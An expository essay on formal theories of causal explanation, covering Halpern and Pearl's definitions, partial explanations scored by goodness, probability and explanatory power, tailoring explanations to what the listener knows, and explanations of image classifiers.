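The 2016 answer seems better, because the April rain explains why the fire came in June rather than May, and storms in both months don't. The 2005 definition can leave the rain out because the explainee can infer it from the fact that storms in both months would have started the fire in May if April had been dry. The 2016 definition uses an intervention that changes the storms but leaves April as it was, so this inference no longer helps and the explanation has to mention the rain.

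The sufficiency condition does not always add the missing fact to the explanation. In another of Borner's examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes or if an arsonist both drops a match and spills petrol. The explainee knows that lightning struck, and also that this arsonist never drops a match without spilling petrol. "The arsonist dropped a match" is then a nontrivial explanation, although a match without petrol never burns this forest. Lightning guarantees a fire in every context in K, so the match satisfies EX1(b) trivially. If the explainee also considers it possible that there was no lightning, no match and no petrol, the match alone fails EX1(b), because intervening to drop the match in that context does not start a fire. As Borner points out, it seems arbitrary that whether the explanation must mention petrol depends on what the explainee knows about lightning.

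### Explanation without structural equations

Halpern and Pass restate the conditions so that applying them requires only some account of what would have happened if things had been different. EX1(b), for example, now requires that at every state in K, if the explanation were true, the explanandum would be true. One can use these conditions with the philosopher David Lewis's theory, in which an "if" statement of this kind is true if its second half holds in the closest worlds where its first half does.

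Structural models allow only conjunctions of primitive events as explanations, but the new conditions also allow statements about beliefs. Alice's belief that a vaccine is effective could then explain why she took it. The new conditions also allow reasoning back from an effect to its causes, which interventions rule out. Suppose the closest world in which Billy does not throw is one in which Suzy does not throw either. The bottle survives in that world, so Billy's throw counts as a cause even though Suzy's rock arrived first. Holding the outside variables fixed restores the usual result that Billy's throw is not a cause.

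Halpern and Pass prove that the new conditions agree with the 2016 definition in structural models, as long as the statements they use are conjunctions of primitive events. The restriction matters because the new version of EX1(a) requires the explanation and some cause to imply a common statement that is not a logical truth. "Suzy threw" and "a dog barked" both imply "Suzy threw or a dog barked", so if we allowed every disjunction, the bark would satisfy this condition.

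The right restriction for other kinds of model is an open question. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a 100-digit code would disarm. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the structural definition, running away is a cause of the explosion, because Bob could have entered the right code. If the new definition bars disjunctions, whether running away is a cause depends on what Bob would have entered if he had stayed, which seems more sensible. But if the code has one digit and Bob has time to try every digit, the structural definition seems to give the better answer.

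### Why 4373 is a sum of two squares

Mathematical facts hold in every possible setting, so an explainee whose knowledge is given by K already knows them all and can never learn one from an explanation. In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern (2024) solves this problem by letting K contain impossible worlds, such as one in which 4373 is not prime.

By a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Suppose the explainee knows the theorem and knows that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1, but not that 4373 is prime. The explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares is then that it is prime and leaves a remainder of 1. The explanation includes the remainder, although the explainee already knows it, because neither fact satisfies EX1 alone. The remainder fails EX1(b) because it does not guarantee that 4373 is a sum of two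 squares. Being prime fails EX1(a) because the explainee considers it possible that 4373 would be a sum of two squares even if it were not prime.

Halpern denies that the calculation 4373 = 62² + 23² is an explanation for such a person. His reason is that the calculation is not a cause in every setting, since a prime with the right remainder would be a sum of two squares anyway. But EX1(a) requires only that an explanation be part of a cause, which the calculation is. If 4373 were still prime but neither the calculation nor the remainder held, it would not be a sum of two squares. In the published version, Halpern allows that the calculation might be an explanation for someone with a different K.

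## A suntan and partial explanations

Both versions of the definition are all-or-nothing. A single setting in K can disqualify an answer, however unlikely that setting is. People are more lenient, as Halpern and Pearl show with an example from Gärdenfors. A friend notices that Victoria is tanned and wonders why. Victoria may have been on holiday in the Canary Islands, it may have been sunny there, and she may have gone to a tanning salon. Most people would be satisfied with "she went to the Canary Islands". This answer counts as an explanation under Gärdenfors's account but not under the 2005 definition.

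Let Trip, Sun and Salon each be 1 if the event happened, so that Tan = max(min(Trip, Sun), Salon). We write a setting as three digits in that order. The friend can see the tan, so K contains the five settings that produce one: (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1). The trip is a cause of the tan in (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). But in (1,0,1) Victoria went to the islands, had no sun, and got her tan from the salon. The trip happened in that setting but was not a cause of the tan, so "she went to the Canary Islands" fails EX2, just as "arsonist 1 did it" failed in the two-match fire.

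"She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" satisfies all four conditions. Halpern and Pearl call this the only complete explanation, but "she went to a tanning salon" also satisfies the conditions, because the salon is a cause of the tan in every setting where she used it.

### Three ways to score an answer

To say how close the trip comes to being an explanation, Halpern and Pearl add probabilities. Let Pr⁻ be the friend's probabilities before seeing the tan, when settings without a tan were still possible. Let Pr be the probabilities afterwards, which we get by conditioning Pr⁻ on the tan. Finally, let K* be what is left of K once we remove every setting in which the proposed explanation X = x is true but is not a sufficient cause of the explanandum. For the trip, K* is K without (1,0,1). Each answer then has three scores:

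- **Goodness** is Pr(K* | X = x): the chance that the proposed explanation, if true, is a cause of what the friend has seen.
- **Probability** is Pr(X = x): the chance that the proposed explanation is true, given the explanandum.
- **Explanatory power** is Pr⁻(K* | X = x): the chance, before the friend saw anything, that X = x would cause the explanandum if it were true.

A partial explanation is a conjunction that explains the explanandum relative to K*, though perhaps not relative to all of K. A full explanation has goodness 1. Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "explanatory power" for what Halpern and Pearl call goodness.

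Suppose that the friend originally gave the trip a chance of 0.2, sun on the islands 0.9 and the salon 0.1, all independent. The five settings with a tan then have these probabilities:

| Trip, Sun, Salon | Before seeing the tan | After seeing the tan | Is the trip a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162 | 0.618 | Yes |
| (1,1,1) | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.069 | Yes |
| (1,0,1) | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.008 | No |
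| (0,1,1) | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.275 | No trip |
| (0,0,1) | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 0.031 | No trip |

The "before" column adds up to 0.262, the prior chance of a tan, and dividing each entry by 0.262 gives the "after" column. The trip has a prior chance of 0.2. Of this, 0.182 falls in settings with a tan and 0.180 in settings where the trip caused it. Its three scores are therefore:

- Goodness: 0.180 / 0.182 = 0.9 / 0.91, or about 0.99
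- Probability: 0.182 / 0.262, or about 0.69
- Explanatory power: 0.180 / 0.2 = 0.9

The same steps give the scores of the other candidates:

| | Goodness | Explanatory power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 0.989 | 0.9 | 0.695 |
| Trip and sun | 1 | 1 | 0.687 |
| Salon | 1 | 1 | 0.382 |
| Sun | 0.714 | 0.2 | 0.962 |

Halpern and Pearl give the trip a goodness of 0.9, which they take to be the chance of sun given that Victoria went to the islands and is tanned. But 0.9 is the chance of sun before the friend saw the tan. Seeing the tan makes sun more likely, because cloudy weather would mean that Victoria had also gone to the salon.

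All these probabilities are the explainee's, so two people who consider the same settings possible may still prefer different answers. Another friend, who thinks there is an even chance that Victoria used a salon, would give the salon a probability of 0.85 and the trip only 0.32. The goodness of the trip would fall to 0.95, but its explanatory power would still be 0.9, because that power depends only on the chance of sun.

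Borner objects that the measure of goodness ignores settings in which the proposed explanation is false. Suppose K contains only (1,1,0), (1,1,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,1), all equally likely. The trip then has goodness 1, although the answer leaves out the sun and the friend does not know that it was sunny. Borner would score it by the probability that the missing part is true, which is 0.75. (Borner's own example has a fifth setting, without a tan, which EX1 excludes, but the objection does not depend on it.) Halpern and Pearl's score is still defensible. In every setting in K where Victoria went to the islands, it was sunny, so a friend who learns of the trip can infer the weather, as the detective could infer the second match from the sneeze.

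### A television with no picture

Adding sunny weather to the trip gives a full explanation of Victoria's tan, but only because Sun is an inside variable. If the weather and the salon were both outside variables, the trip would still be a good partial explanation, but no conjunction could complete it, and the tan would have no full explanation.

Halpern and Pearl's other example of an event without an explanation is a television that has sound but no picture. The only cause its owner knows of is a faulty picture tube, but sometimes the picture disappears even though the tube works. Let Tube be 1 if the tube works and Picture be 1 if there is a picture. The outside variable U₀ determines the state of the tube, and U₁ is 1 if some unknown factor blanks the screen:

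- Tube = U₀
- Picture = Tube if U₁ = 0, and 0 if U₁ = 1

With settings written as (U₀, U₁), K consists of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the settings in which there is no picture. "The tube is faulty" is true in (0,0) and (0,1), but it is a cause only in (0,0). In (0,1) a new tube would not bring the picture back, and there is no other inside variable we could change to reveal a dependence, so the faulty tube fails EX2. "There is no picture" is trivially a cause of itself, but the owner already knows it, so it fails EX4. Nothing else in the model could be a cause, so the missing picture has no explanation. But if the unknown factor is present in one in ten cases of a faulty tube, the faulty tube is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9.

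We can name the unknown factor by adding an inside variable, Other = U₁, and rewriting the last equation as Picture = min(Tube, 1 − Other). "Something else went wrong", or Other = 1, is then an explanation, because it is true in (0,1) and (1,1) and is a cause in both. The faulty tube also becomes a full explanation, because in (0,1) we can now hold Other at 0, and the picture then depends on the tube.

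The owner knows no more about televisions than before. Halpern and Pearl remark that people often create explanations by adding names, as when they invoke gods to explain what they otherwise cannot, or when doctors name clusters of symptoms so they can use the names as explanations. Their conditions cannot distinguish a name for a known mechanism from a name for "whatever else it was". The 2016 version does not help, since its results for the faulty tube are the same with and without the new variable. As with disjunctions, the modeller has to judge which variables are worth including.

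### A falling barometer

Gärdenfors does not need partial explanations to accept Victoria's trip, because his conditions concern only probabilities. Urszula Chajewska and Halpern (1997), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, describe his account as one about surprise. People ask why something is true when they already believe it but would not have expected it. To measure the surprise, we take the explainee's beliefs and remove the explanandum, changing as little else as possible. Gärdenfors calls this step contraction. It can have more than one result, but if the explainee has simply observed the explanandum, we can use the probabilities from before the observation, Pr⁻. Then X explains E if:

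- Pr(E) = 1, the counterpart of EX1.
- 0 < Pr(X) < 1, the counterpart of EX4.
- Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E). Learning X would have made E more likely.

Gärdenfors measures explanatory power by the increase, Pr⁻(E | X) − Pr⁻(E). The second term is the same for every explanation of E, so we can rank them by Pr⁻(E | X) alone. For Victoria's trip, Pr⁻(E | X) is 0.182 / 0.2 = 0.91, well above the 0.262 chance of a tan without that information. This is slightly more than Halpern and Pearl's 0.9, because Gärdenfors counts the setting in which Victoria went to the islands but got her tan from the salon.

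The difference is tiny here, but it is decisive in other cases. A falling barometer makes rain much more likely, so under Gärdenfors's conditions it explains the rain with high power. Under Halpern and Pearl's measure it has no power. Forcing the needle back up would not stop the rain, so the barometer is not a cause of rain in any setting, and K* contains no setting in which the barometer falls.

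Gärdenfors was aware of this problem. He would call a symptom an explanation of a disease, but not a causal explanation, which must meet a further condition. Chajewska and Halpern reply that all explanations are causal, and that the symptom seems to explain the disease because we confuse two questions. If Bob asks a doctor why David has a disease, naming a symptom doesn't answer him. If Bob asks why the doctor believes that David has the disease, the symptom is a good answer, because noticing it helped cause the belief. Similarly, the barometer can explain why someone expects rain.

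Worse, Gärdenfors's conditions allow nonsensical explanations. "Victoria is tanned and a coin landed heads" guarantees that Victoria is tanned, and a friend who has not seen the coin does not yet know that the whole statement is true. The statement therefore counts as an explanation of the tan, with the greatest possible power. Gärdenfors's further condition for causal explanations does not exclude it if the coin has nothing to do with the tan, but Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition does, because the coin is unnecessary.

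Chajewska and Halpern also propose measuring power by a ratio, Pr⁻(E | X) / Pr⁻(E). Raising a probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 seems a much larger achievement than raising it from 0.500001 to 0.51. The difference is the same in both cases, but the ratio is about 10,000 in the first and 1.02 in the second. The choice between ratio and difference matters only when we compare explanations of different facts, because both rank explanations of the same fact in the same order.

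Borner argues that Halpern and Pearl's own measure of power fails for a coin that lands tails nine times in ten. If Lena tosses it and it lands heads, the toss is a very weak explanation of the result, but Borner calculates that it has the maximum power of 1. In this calculation, Borner includes settings in K where the coin lands tails, but EX1 excludes those settings. Without them, the power of the toss is 0.1.

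### Oxygen and the most probable world

Many researchers in artificial intelligence took the opposite approach and looked for the state of the world that is most probable given the evidence. In Pearl's 1988 version, an explanation assigns a value to every variable. For Victoria this gives (1,1,0), a sunny trip and no salon, with a probability of 0.618.

This is a sensible answer, but it can change when we describe the world in more detail. Suppose the model also includes which of three islands Victoria visited, and the friend considers them equally likely. Each version of the sunny trip without the salon now has a probability of 0.206, so the most probable world is (0,1,1), where she stayed at home and used the salon. Pearl noticed this problem himself, and gave the example of a patient whose symptom leaves a 0.8 probability of perfect health and a 0.2 probability of a fatal disease. If we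 then divide the healthy case by which of eight equally likely holidays the patient might take, each healthy world has a probability of 0.1, and the fatal disease becomes the best explanation of the symptom.

We could avoid this by allowing explanations that mention only some of the variables. But then the most probable explanation tends to be something that was almost certain anyway. In Victoria's case, "it was sunny in the Canary Islands" has a probability of 0.962, far higher than that of the trip or the salon. For a forest fire, the most probable explanation would be the presence of oxygen.

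Halpern and Pearl's EX4 excludes oxygen as an explanation of a forest fire if the explainee knows that oxygen was present. But if the explainee allows for even one far-fetched setting in which another gas fed the fire, oxygen becomes a partial explanation with high goodness and probability. Only its explanatory power is low, because forests are full of oxygen and rarely burn. Explanatory power therefore measures how informative an explanation is, which EX4 does not.

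### When the scores disagree

Chajewska and Halpern want to consider both how likely an explanation was beforehand and how much it raises the chance of what it explains. They imagine a bag of 100 coins, of which 99 land heads nine times in ten and one lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it, and it lands tails. The prior chance of tails is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.108.

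| The coin favours | Prior chance | Power (ratio) | Probability after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.99 | 0.1 / 0.108 = 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Tails | 0.01 | 0.9 / 0.108 = 8.33 | 0.08 |

By Bayes' rule, the last column is the product of the other two. The most probable explanation is that the coin landed tails because it favours heads, which hardly makes the result less surprising. If we choose the most powerful explanation instead, we have to believe that someone happened to draw the one odd coin in a hundred.

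Chajewska and Halpern therefore keep an explanation's prior chance and its power as separate measures. One explanation is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both. The two coins are incomparable, so the user has to decide which measure matters more. Candidate explanations must also come before the explanandum in the causal structure, which excludes the barometer.

For Victoria, "trip and sun" is a better explanation than the salon, because both guarantee a tan and the sunny trip was more likely beforehand. But neither "trip" nor "trip and sun" ranks above the other, because adding the sun raises the explanatory power and lowers the prior probability. Chajewska and Halpern give a similar example of a sheltered patch of lawn that is wet after a night of rain. "It rained and was very windy" has more explanatory power than "it rained" but was less likely. They would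 have a system offer both answers and let the user choose. They also assume that the user knows exactly what the system knows, which they admit is unrealistic.

Neither approach fully explains why people are satisfied with the trip alone as an explanation. Leaving out the sun raises the probability only from 0.687 to 0.695, which is little reason to prefer the shorter answer. A later definition of partial explanation, in Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), does better. It adapts the 2016 version by replacing goodness with two numbers. The first, α, is the chance that some part of the explanation is at least part of a cause, given that the explanation and the explanandum are both true. The second, β, is the chance that making the explanation true by intervention would bring about the explanandum.

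If K includes the settings without a tan, the trip has α = 0.180 / 0.182, or about 0.99, and β = 0.91. Suppose the friend accepts an α of at least 0.95 and a β of at least 0.9. The trip alone meets both thresholds, and because Chockler and Halpern also require minimality, "and it was sunny" is superfluous. A stricter friend, who wants a β of at least 0.95, would still need to hear about the sun. The new definition thus allows the short answer for some thresholds, but someone has to set them.

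Kinney (2023), in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, identifies two common assumptions about causal explanations: other things being equal, they are more powerful if they give more of the causal history and if they make the effect easier to predict. Adding the sun to an explanation that mentions Victoria's trip does both. But adding an event can't make the whole explanation more likely to be true, and may make it less likely. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further by tying the value of an explanation to what the listener gains from it.

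Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that their definition gives no way to weigh goodness, power and probability against each other. In 2024, Halpern still treated probability and the chance of satisfying the conditions as separate considerations, with no rule for combining them. In the case of the tan, the friend can have a slightly more probable answer or one that guarantees the tan, and the definition doesn't settle which is better.

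## A lung cancer and two people who ask about it

Mr Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing and now has lung cancer. A close friend asks why he got it. The friend knows about his job but has never heard that asbestos is dangerous. A doctor who has just met him asks the same question, knowing what asbestos does to the lungs but not where he worked. The friend therefore needs to hear that asbestos can cause lung cancer, while the doctor needs to hear that Mr Johansson worked with it.

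Halpern and Pearl take this example from Gärdenfors and put it in the introduction to their 2005 paper, before any formal definition. They write that an explanation for someone like the friend would not include the job but may include a causal model connecting asbestos fibres with cancer. For someone like the doctor, the explanation would include the job and leave out the model. So they intended from the start that two people who ask the same question should get different answers.

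In their 1997 version of the example, Chajewska and Halpern also consider a stranger who knows neither fact. The stranger needs to hear both that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos and that 70% of people who work with it develop lung cancer. They argue that the statistic helps only because we read it causally, which we would not do with a similar statistic about barometers and storms.

The basic definition can't represent the friend, because there K contains only settings of a single model. The friend's uncertainty is about the equations.

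### Adding a law to the facts

In the general definition of 2005, K contains pairs (M, u) of a model and a setting. An explanation is also a pair, (ψ, X = x), where ψ is a statement about how the world works and X = x is a conjunction about what happened. Halpern and Pearl's example of a ψ is "prayers do not cause fires", which means changing whether anyone prays would never change whether there is a fire. They call ψ valid in a model, written M ⊨ ψ, if it is true in every setting of that model, including settings the explainee has ruled out.

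The pair (ψ, X = x) is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

- **EX1.** (M, u) ⊨ φ for every (M, u) in K.
- **EX2.** X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every (M, u) in K such that M ⊨ ψ and (M, u) ⊨ X = x.
- **EX3.** The pair is minimal. No other pair satisfies EX2 using only events from X = x and a statement ψ′ that is valid in every model in K where ψ is valid.
- **EX4.** (M, u) ⊨ ¬(X = x) for some (M, u) in K, and (M′, u′) ⊨ X = x for some (M′, u′) in K.

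The statement ψ rules out models, and X = x has to be a cause in the models that remain. EX3 requires both parts to be minimal. For this to work, we have to treat two wordings of the same ψ as one statement, because otherwise a paraphrase of ψ would stop any explanation from being minimal. If the explainee already knows the right model, ψ can be trivially true, and the definition reduces to the basic one.

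Halpern and Pearl also allow models that include probabilities. Then ψ can be a statement such as "with probability 0.9, working with asbestos causes lung cancer", so an explanation can include the statistics that Gärdenfors wanted.

### Syphilis and paresis

Halpern and Pearl apply the general definition to a well-known example from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. When Scriven wrote, no other relevant factor was known. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, yet it does not make paresis likely, which is awkward for any account that requires an explanation to make what it explains highly probable.

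Let Syphilis and Paresis be inside variables. The outside variable U₁ determines whether the patient has syphilis, and U₂ is 1 if the patient has an unknown disposition to paresis. The model Halpern and Pearl describe then has these equations:

- Syphilis = U₁
- Paresis = min(Syphilis, U₂)

Someone who knows this model and learns that a patient has paresis can work out that U₁ and U₂ are both 1. K then contains only one pair, so there is nothing left to explain. For someone who does not know the model, Halpern and Pearl give the explanation (ψ_P, Syphilis = 1), where ψ_P is a statement that characterises the model. The low probability of paresis does not undermine this explanation, because EX2 concerns only pairs in K, where the patient has paresis, and in this model the patient would not have it without syphilis.

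ψ_P may contain more than the explainee needs. Suppose the explainee also takes seriously a model in which syphilis always leads to paresis and another in which the disposition is enough by itself. "Nobody gets paresis without syphilis", or [Syphilis ← 0](Paresis = 0), rules out only the model in which the disposition is enough. In both of the others, syphilis is a cause whenever the patient has both conditions. The shorter statement therefore satisfies EX2, and EX3 rejects ψ_P. This fits the description in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), where the statement about the model gives the explainee just enough information to understand the causes.

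The explanation leaves open why this patient developed paresis when most people with syphilis do not. The disposition is an outside variable, so it cannot be part of any explanation.

Mr Johansson's friend already knows about the job. In Scriven's example, Halpern and Pearl's explainee does not know the model, but nothing in the story indicates that this person knows about the syphilis. The example therefore does not test what happens when the explainee knows the fact but not the law.

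### The friend's answer fails

To test the definition on Mr Johansson, suppose for simplicity that smoking always causes lung cancer and that the only doubt is whether asbestos does too. Let Asbestos, Smoking and Cancer each be 1 if the statement is true of him. There are two possible models:

- Harmful (H): Cancer = max(Asbestos, Smoking)
- Harmless (N): Cancer = Smoking

We write H(1,0) for the harmful model in the setting where he worked with asbestos and did not smoke. None of the three people knows whether he smoked.

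| Explainee | K | Intended answer | Result under the 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | H(1,0), H(0,1), H(1,1) | He worked with asbestos | Explanation |
| Stranger | H(1,0), H(0,1), H(1,1), N(0,1), N(1,1) | He worked with asbestos, which causes cancer | Explanation |
| Friend | H(1,0), H(1,1), N(1,1) | Asbestos causes cancer | Fails EX4 |

The doctor needs no ψ. Asbestos = 1 is a cause of the cancer in H(1,0) and H(1,1), and it is false in H(0,1), so it meets all four conditions.

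For the stranger, let ψ be [Asbestos ← 1](Cancer = 1), or "working with asbestos gives him cancer". This is valid in H but not in N, because in N a non-smoker who works with asbestos stays healthy. The pair (ψ, Asbestos = 1) satisfies EX2 because asbestos is a cause in both of the H settings where he worked with it. We cannot drop ψ, because in N(1,1) he worked with asbestos but only the smoking caused his cancer. EX4 holds because the stranger does not know about the job.

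The same pair seems right for the friend, and it passes the first three conditions:

- EX1 holds because he has cancer in all three pairs.
- EX2 holds because asbestos is a cause in H(1,0) and H(1,1).
- EX3 holds because without ψ we would again have to include N(1,1), where asbestos is not a cause.
- EX4 fails because Asbestos = 1 is true in all three pairs. The friend already knows it.

A different ψ would not help, because EX4 does not mention ψ. We also cannot leave out the job and give ψ alone, because EX2 requires the events to be a cause, and an empty conjunction is never a cause. "He smoked" still counts as an explanation for the friend, but the definition as printed excludes the answer that the paper's introduction was meant to support.

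### Four ways to repair it

The simplest repair is to apply EX4 to the whole pair. K would have to contain some (M, u) in which ψ is valid and X = x is true, and some (M′, u′) in which at least one of these fails. The friend's answer then passes, because ψ is not valid in N. The answers for the doctor and the stranger stay the same, and the job and the danger together still cannot be an explanation for someone who already knows both. Chajewska and Halpern used a condition of this kind in 1997, requiring the causal mechanism and the facts together to have a probability less than 1.

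This change also removes a second flaw. As printed, EX4 does not require the two halves of an explanation to be compatible. The friend could be told "asbestos does not cause cancer, and he did not smoke", which the friend knows cannot be true, since Mr Johansson would then be healthy. But EX2 holds trivially, because K contains no pair in which the model is N and he did not smoke. EX4 holds because "he did not smoke" is true in H(1,0) and false in the other two pairs. The answer is also minimal, so it meets all four conditions. It would fail EX4 if that condition covered the whole pair.

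The repaired explanation still mentions the job, which Halpern and Pearl's introduction leaves out for the friend. One could treat the job as an unspoken part of the explanation. Borner's definition, as *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* restates it, lets a conjunction that the explainee already knows complete the cause, so the explanation need only supply the rest. Borner also defines an "actual explanation", whose events the explainee already accepts. His definition assumes a known model, so it does not apply to the friend at first. But once the friend learns that asbestos is harmful, K shrinks to H(1,0) and H(1,1), and the job becomes an actual explanation of the cancer. This seems a natural way to describe learning why a long-familiar fact matters.

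Halpern's 2016 version allows known facts and calls the resulting explanations trivial. That change alone does not make the friend's answer count as an explanation. *Mathematical Explanations* states the 2016 conditions for a K made of pairs of model and setting, but an explanation there is still only a conjunction of events. The job fails EX1(a) in N(1,1), where it is not part of a cause. If we add ψ and test the conditions only in models where ψ is valid, the job passes. But if EX4 still tests only the events, the explanation counts as trivial, even though it gives the news that asbestos causes cancer.

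A modeller could instead treat the law as a fact, represented by an inside variable Hazard that is 1 if asbestos causes cancer. The equation is then Cancer = max(min(Asbestos, Hazard), Smoking), which has the same form as the equation for Victoria's tan. The basic definition now gives all three people the intended answers. The friend gets Hazard = 1 alone, the doctor gets Asbestos = 1, and the stranger, who is in the same position as the friend wondering about Victoria's holiday, gets both.

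The drawback is that the modeller has to foresee every law an explainee might doubt and give it a variable. Treating laws as variables also blurs the distinction between general causal knowledge, which Halpern and Pearl put in the equations, and particular events. Applying EX4 to the whole pair keeps that distinction and changes less, so it seems the better repair. Experiments would have to settle whether listeners mind hearing a fact they already know.

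### Finding out who is asking

All these repairs assume that the explainer knows what is in K. A hospital's software may have no information about whether it is answering the friend or the doctor. Chajewska and Halpern left modelling the user's knowledge for later. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2025) propose in *Tailoring explanations through conversation* that the explainer find out by offering an explanation and asking which parts the explainee can follow.

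They use justification logic instead of causal models. Ordinary logics of knowledge can express that someone knows A, and justification logic can also express that she uses a particular piece of evidence or reasoning, t, to justify A. An explanation is a tree of statements. Its leaves are hypotheses, its root is the claim to be explained, and each step derives a statement from the ones above it. The explainee understands the explanation if she can justify every hypothesis and every step.

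Luo and colleagues allow for people who miss conclusions that their evidence supports. In their account, an explanation can help someone by connecting things she can already justify. Halpern and Pearl's definition rules this out because they assume that the person receiving the explanation is a perfect reasoner.

After hearing an explanation, the explainee returns a tree of the same shape filled with 1s and 0s. A hypothesis gets a 1 if she can justify it. A derived statement gets a 1 if she understands the whole part of the explanation that leads to it, so a 0 anywhere forces a 0 on everything derived from it. The explainer then discards every possible state of the world that conflicts with this feedback. (In *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), an earlier version of the work, the explainer received this information directly, without having to infer it.)

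Suppose the explainer starts with "Mr Johansson worked with asbestos, so he got lung cancer":

| Explainee | Feedback on the job | Feedback on the cancer | What the explainer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 1 | 0 | The friend cannot justify the step from asbestos to cancer |
| Doctor | 0 | 0 | The doctor cannot justify the claim about the job |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | The stranger cannot justify the claim about the job |

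One round is enough to tell the friend from the doctor, but not the doctor from the stranger, because when a hypothesis gets a 0, the explainer cannot tell whether the step that depends on it is also a problem. It has to establish the job before it can find out that the stranger doesn't know about asbestos either.

The explainer next chooses between explaining the part that failed and finding another explanation of the original claim. It considers only explanations that it can fully justify and that contain nothing it knows the explainee cannot justify. Among these, it prefers the one with the fewest hypotheses and steps that the explainee might be unable to justify. If two tie, it prefers the one with fewer steps. The explainer therefore leaves out the support for any intermediate statement that it is sure the explainee can already justify.

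In Luo and colleagues' example, a user asks a chatbot why she should drink more water. The chatbot knows only that she is sick. It answers that sickness can lead to fluid loss, which drinking helps to replace. Her feedback is 1 for being sick, 0 for the fluid loss and 0 for the conclusion, which indicates that she doesn't see why sickness would lead to fluid loss. The chatbot could explain why, but that would be complicated, so it switches to a simpler explanation, that being sick makes her thirsty and thirst is a reason to drink. She gives all three steps a 1, and the conversation ends.

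Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation can always succeed if the explainer is aware of an explanation of the claim that the explainee understands. There is then a sequence of explanations, each the most preferred at its turn, after which the explainee can justify the claim and her last feedback contains only 1s. The explainer eventually reaches an explanation that works because her feedback never leads him to discard one she could follow, and there are only finitely many to try. This requires her feedback to be truthful. If a friend politely claimed to follow the step from asbestos to cancer when she didn't, the conversation would end too early.

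The condition is strict, because the explainee must already be able to justify every hypothesis and step in the successful explanation. The friend might be able to do this if she accepts that asbestos workers inhale fibres, that the fibres damage the lungs and that such damage can lead to cancer. But the doctor cannot take the explainer's word about the job, because hearing an explanation gives the explainee new justifications only for derived statements, not for hypotheses. The explainer would have to derive the statement about the job from something the doctor already accepts, such as an entry in Mr Johansson's medical record. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, by contrast, the explainer can just tell the doctor about the job.

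The trees also need not follow causes. Luo and colleagues note that their definition agrees with Hempel's view of explanation, and it has the same weakness. An explainee could understand a derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow, and the conversation would end successfully even though the shadow does not cause the height. The feedback would be more useful to someone who wants causal explanations if the explainer used it to work out K and then applied Halpern and Pearl's conditions.

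Understanding an explanation is also different from accepting it. Luo and colleagues leave acceptance for future work, and give the example of a driver who tells a police officer that he was speeding because he was on his way to a party.

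## A classified image and thousands of pixel events

Every explanation so far has had only one or two conjuncts, and we could find it by going through K one setting at a time. A program that explains a neural network's output has a much larger search to do. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern consider networks that give a picture a label such as "cat". They treat each pixel value as a primitive event and the label as the explanandum, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 events that could go into the conjunction.

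Chockler and Halpern's model has an inside variable for each pixel and one, O, for the label. The outside variables determine the pixels, and the network is the equation for O. No pixel depends on any other and every combination of values is possible, so each setting corresponds to one image and K is a set of images. They apply EX1 to EX3 of the 2016 definition, so an explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that produces the label when imposed on any image in K. In every image in K that has both those values and the label, at least one of the values must also be part of a cause of the label.

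### Three pixels

Take an image with three pixels in a row, Left, Middle and Right, each 1 if bright and 0 if dark. A classifier gives the label "edge" if at least one of the first two pixels is bright and the third is dark:

- Edge = min(max(Left, Middle), 1 − Right)

Suppose we want to explain why the image (1,1,0) gets this label, and K contains all eight possible images. Left = 1 is not sufficient, because (1,0,1) has a bright left pixel and no edge. Left = 1 ∧ Right = 0 is sufficient, because setting both values gives an edge whatever the middle pixel is. In any image with both values, brightening the right pixel would remove the label, so Right = 0 is a cause. Neither half is sufficient alone, so the conjunction is an explanation. Middle = 1 ∧ Right = 0 is also an explanation, by the same reasoning.

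Now suppose that K contains only the image itself and the versions of it that we get by covering some of its pixels with black or with white. The explanation changes each time:

| K | Images in K | Explanations of "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| All images | All eight | Left bright and right dark; middle bright and right dark |
| The image and its coverings in black | (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,0) | Left bright; middle bright |
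| The image and its coverings in white | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | Right dark |

All three rows use the same classifier and image. With black coverings, the right pixel is dark in every image in K, so the explanation can leave it out. With white coverings, the other two pixels are always bright, so the explanation need only mention the right pixel.

Mothilal and colleagues, who applied the 2016 definition to classifiers in 2021, let K contain all images. They also required some part of the explanation to be a complete cause by itself in every image. Chockler and Halpern object that this makes explanations too long. If a classifier responds whenever at least one of three pixels is lit, any one lit pixel seems a good explanation, but under this requirement only all three together count as one. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. Under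 the 2016 definition, each pair counts as a separate explanation if K contains the original image and copies of it with parts covered. Chockler and Halpern find that most existing tools give answers of this kind.

### What a practical tool checks

One such tool is ReX, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. ReX covers the whole image with a predefined value, usually black, and looks for a small set of pixels that restores the label when uncovered. If the covered image already has the label, the explanation is the empty set.

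| 2016 condition | What ReX does |
|---|---|
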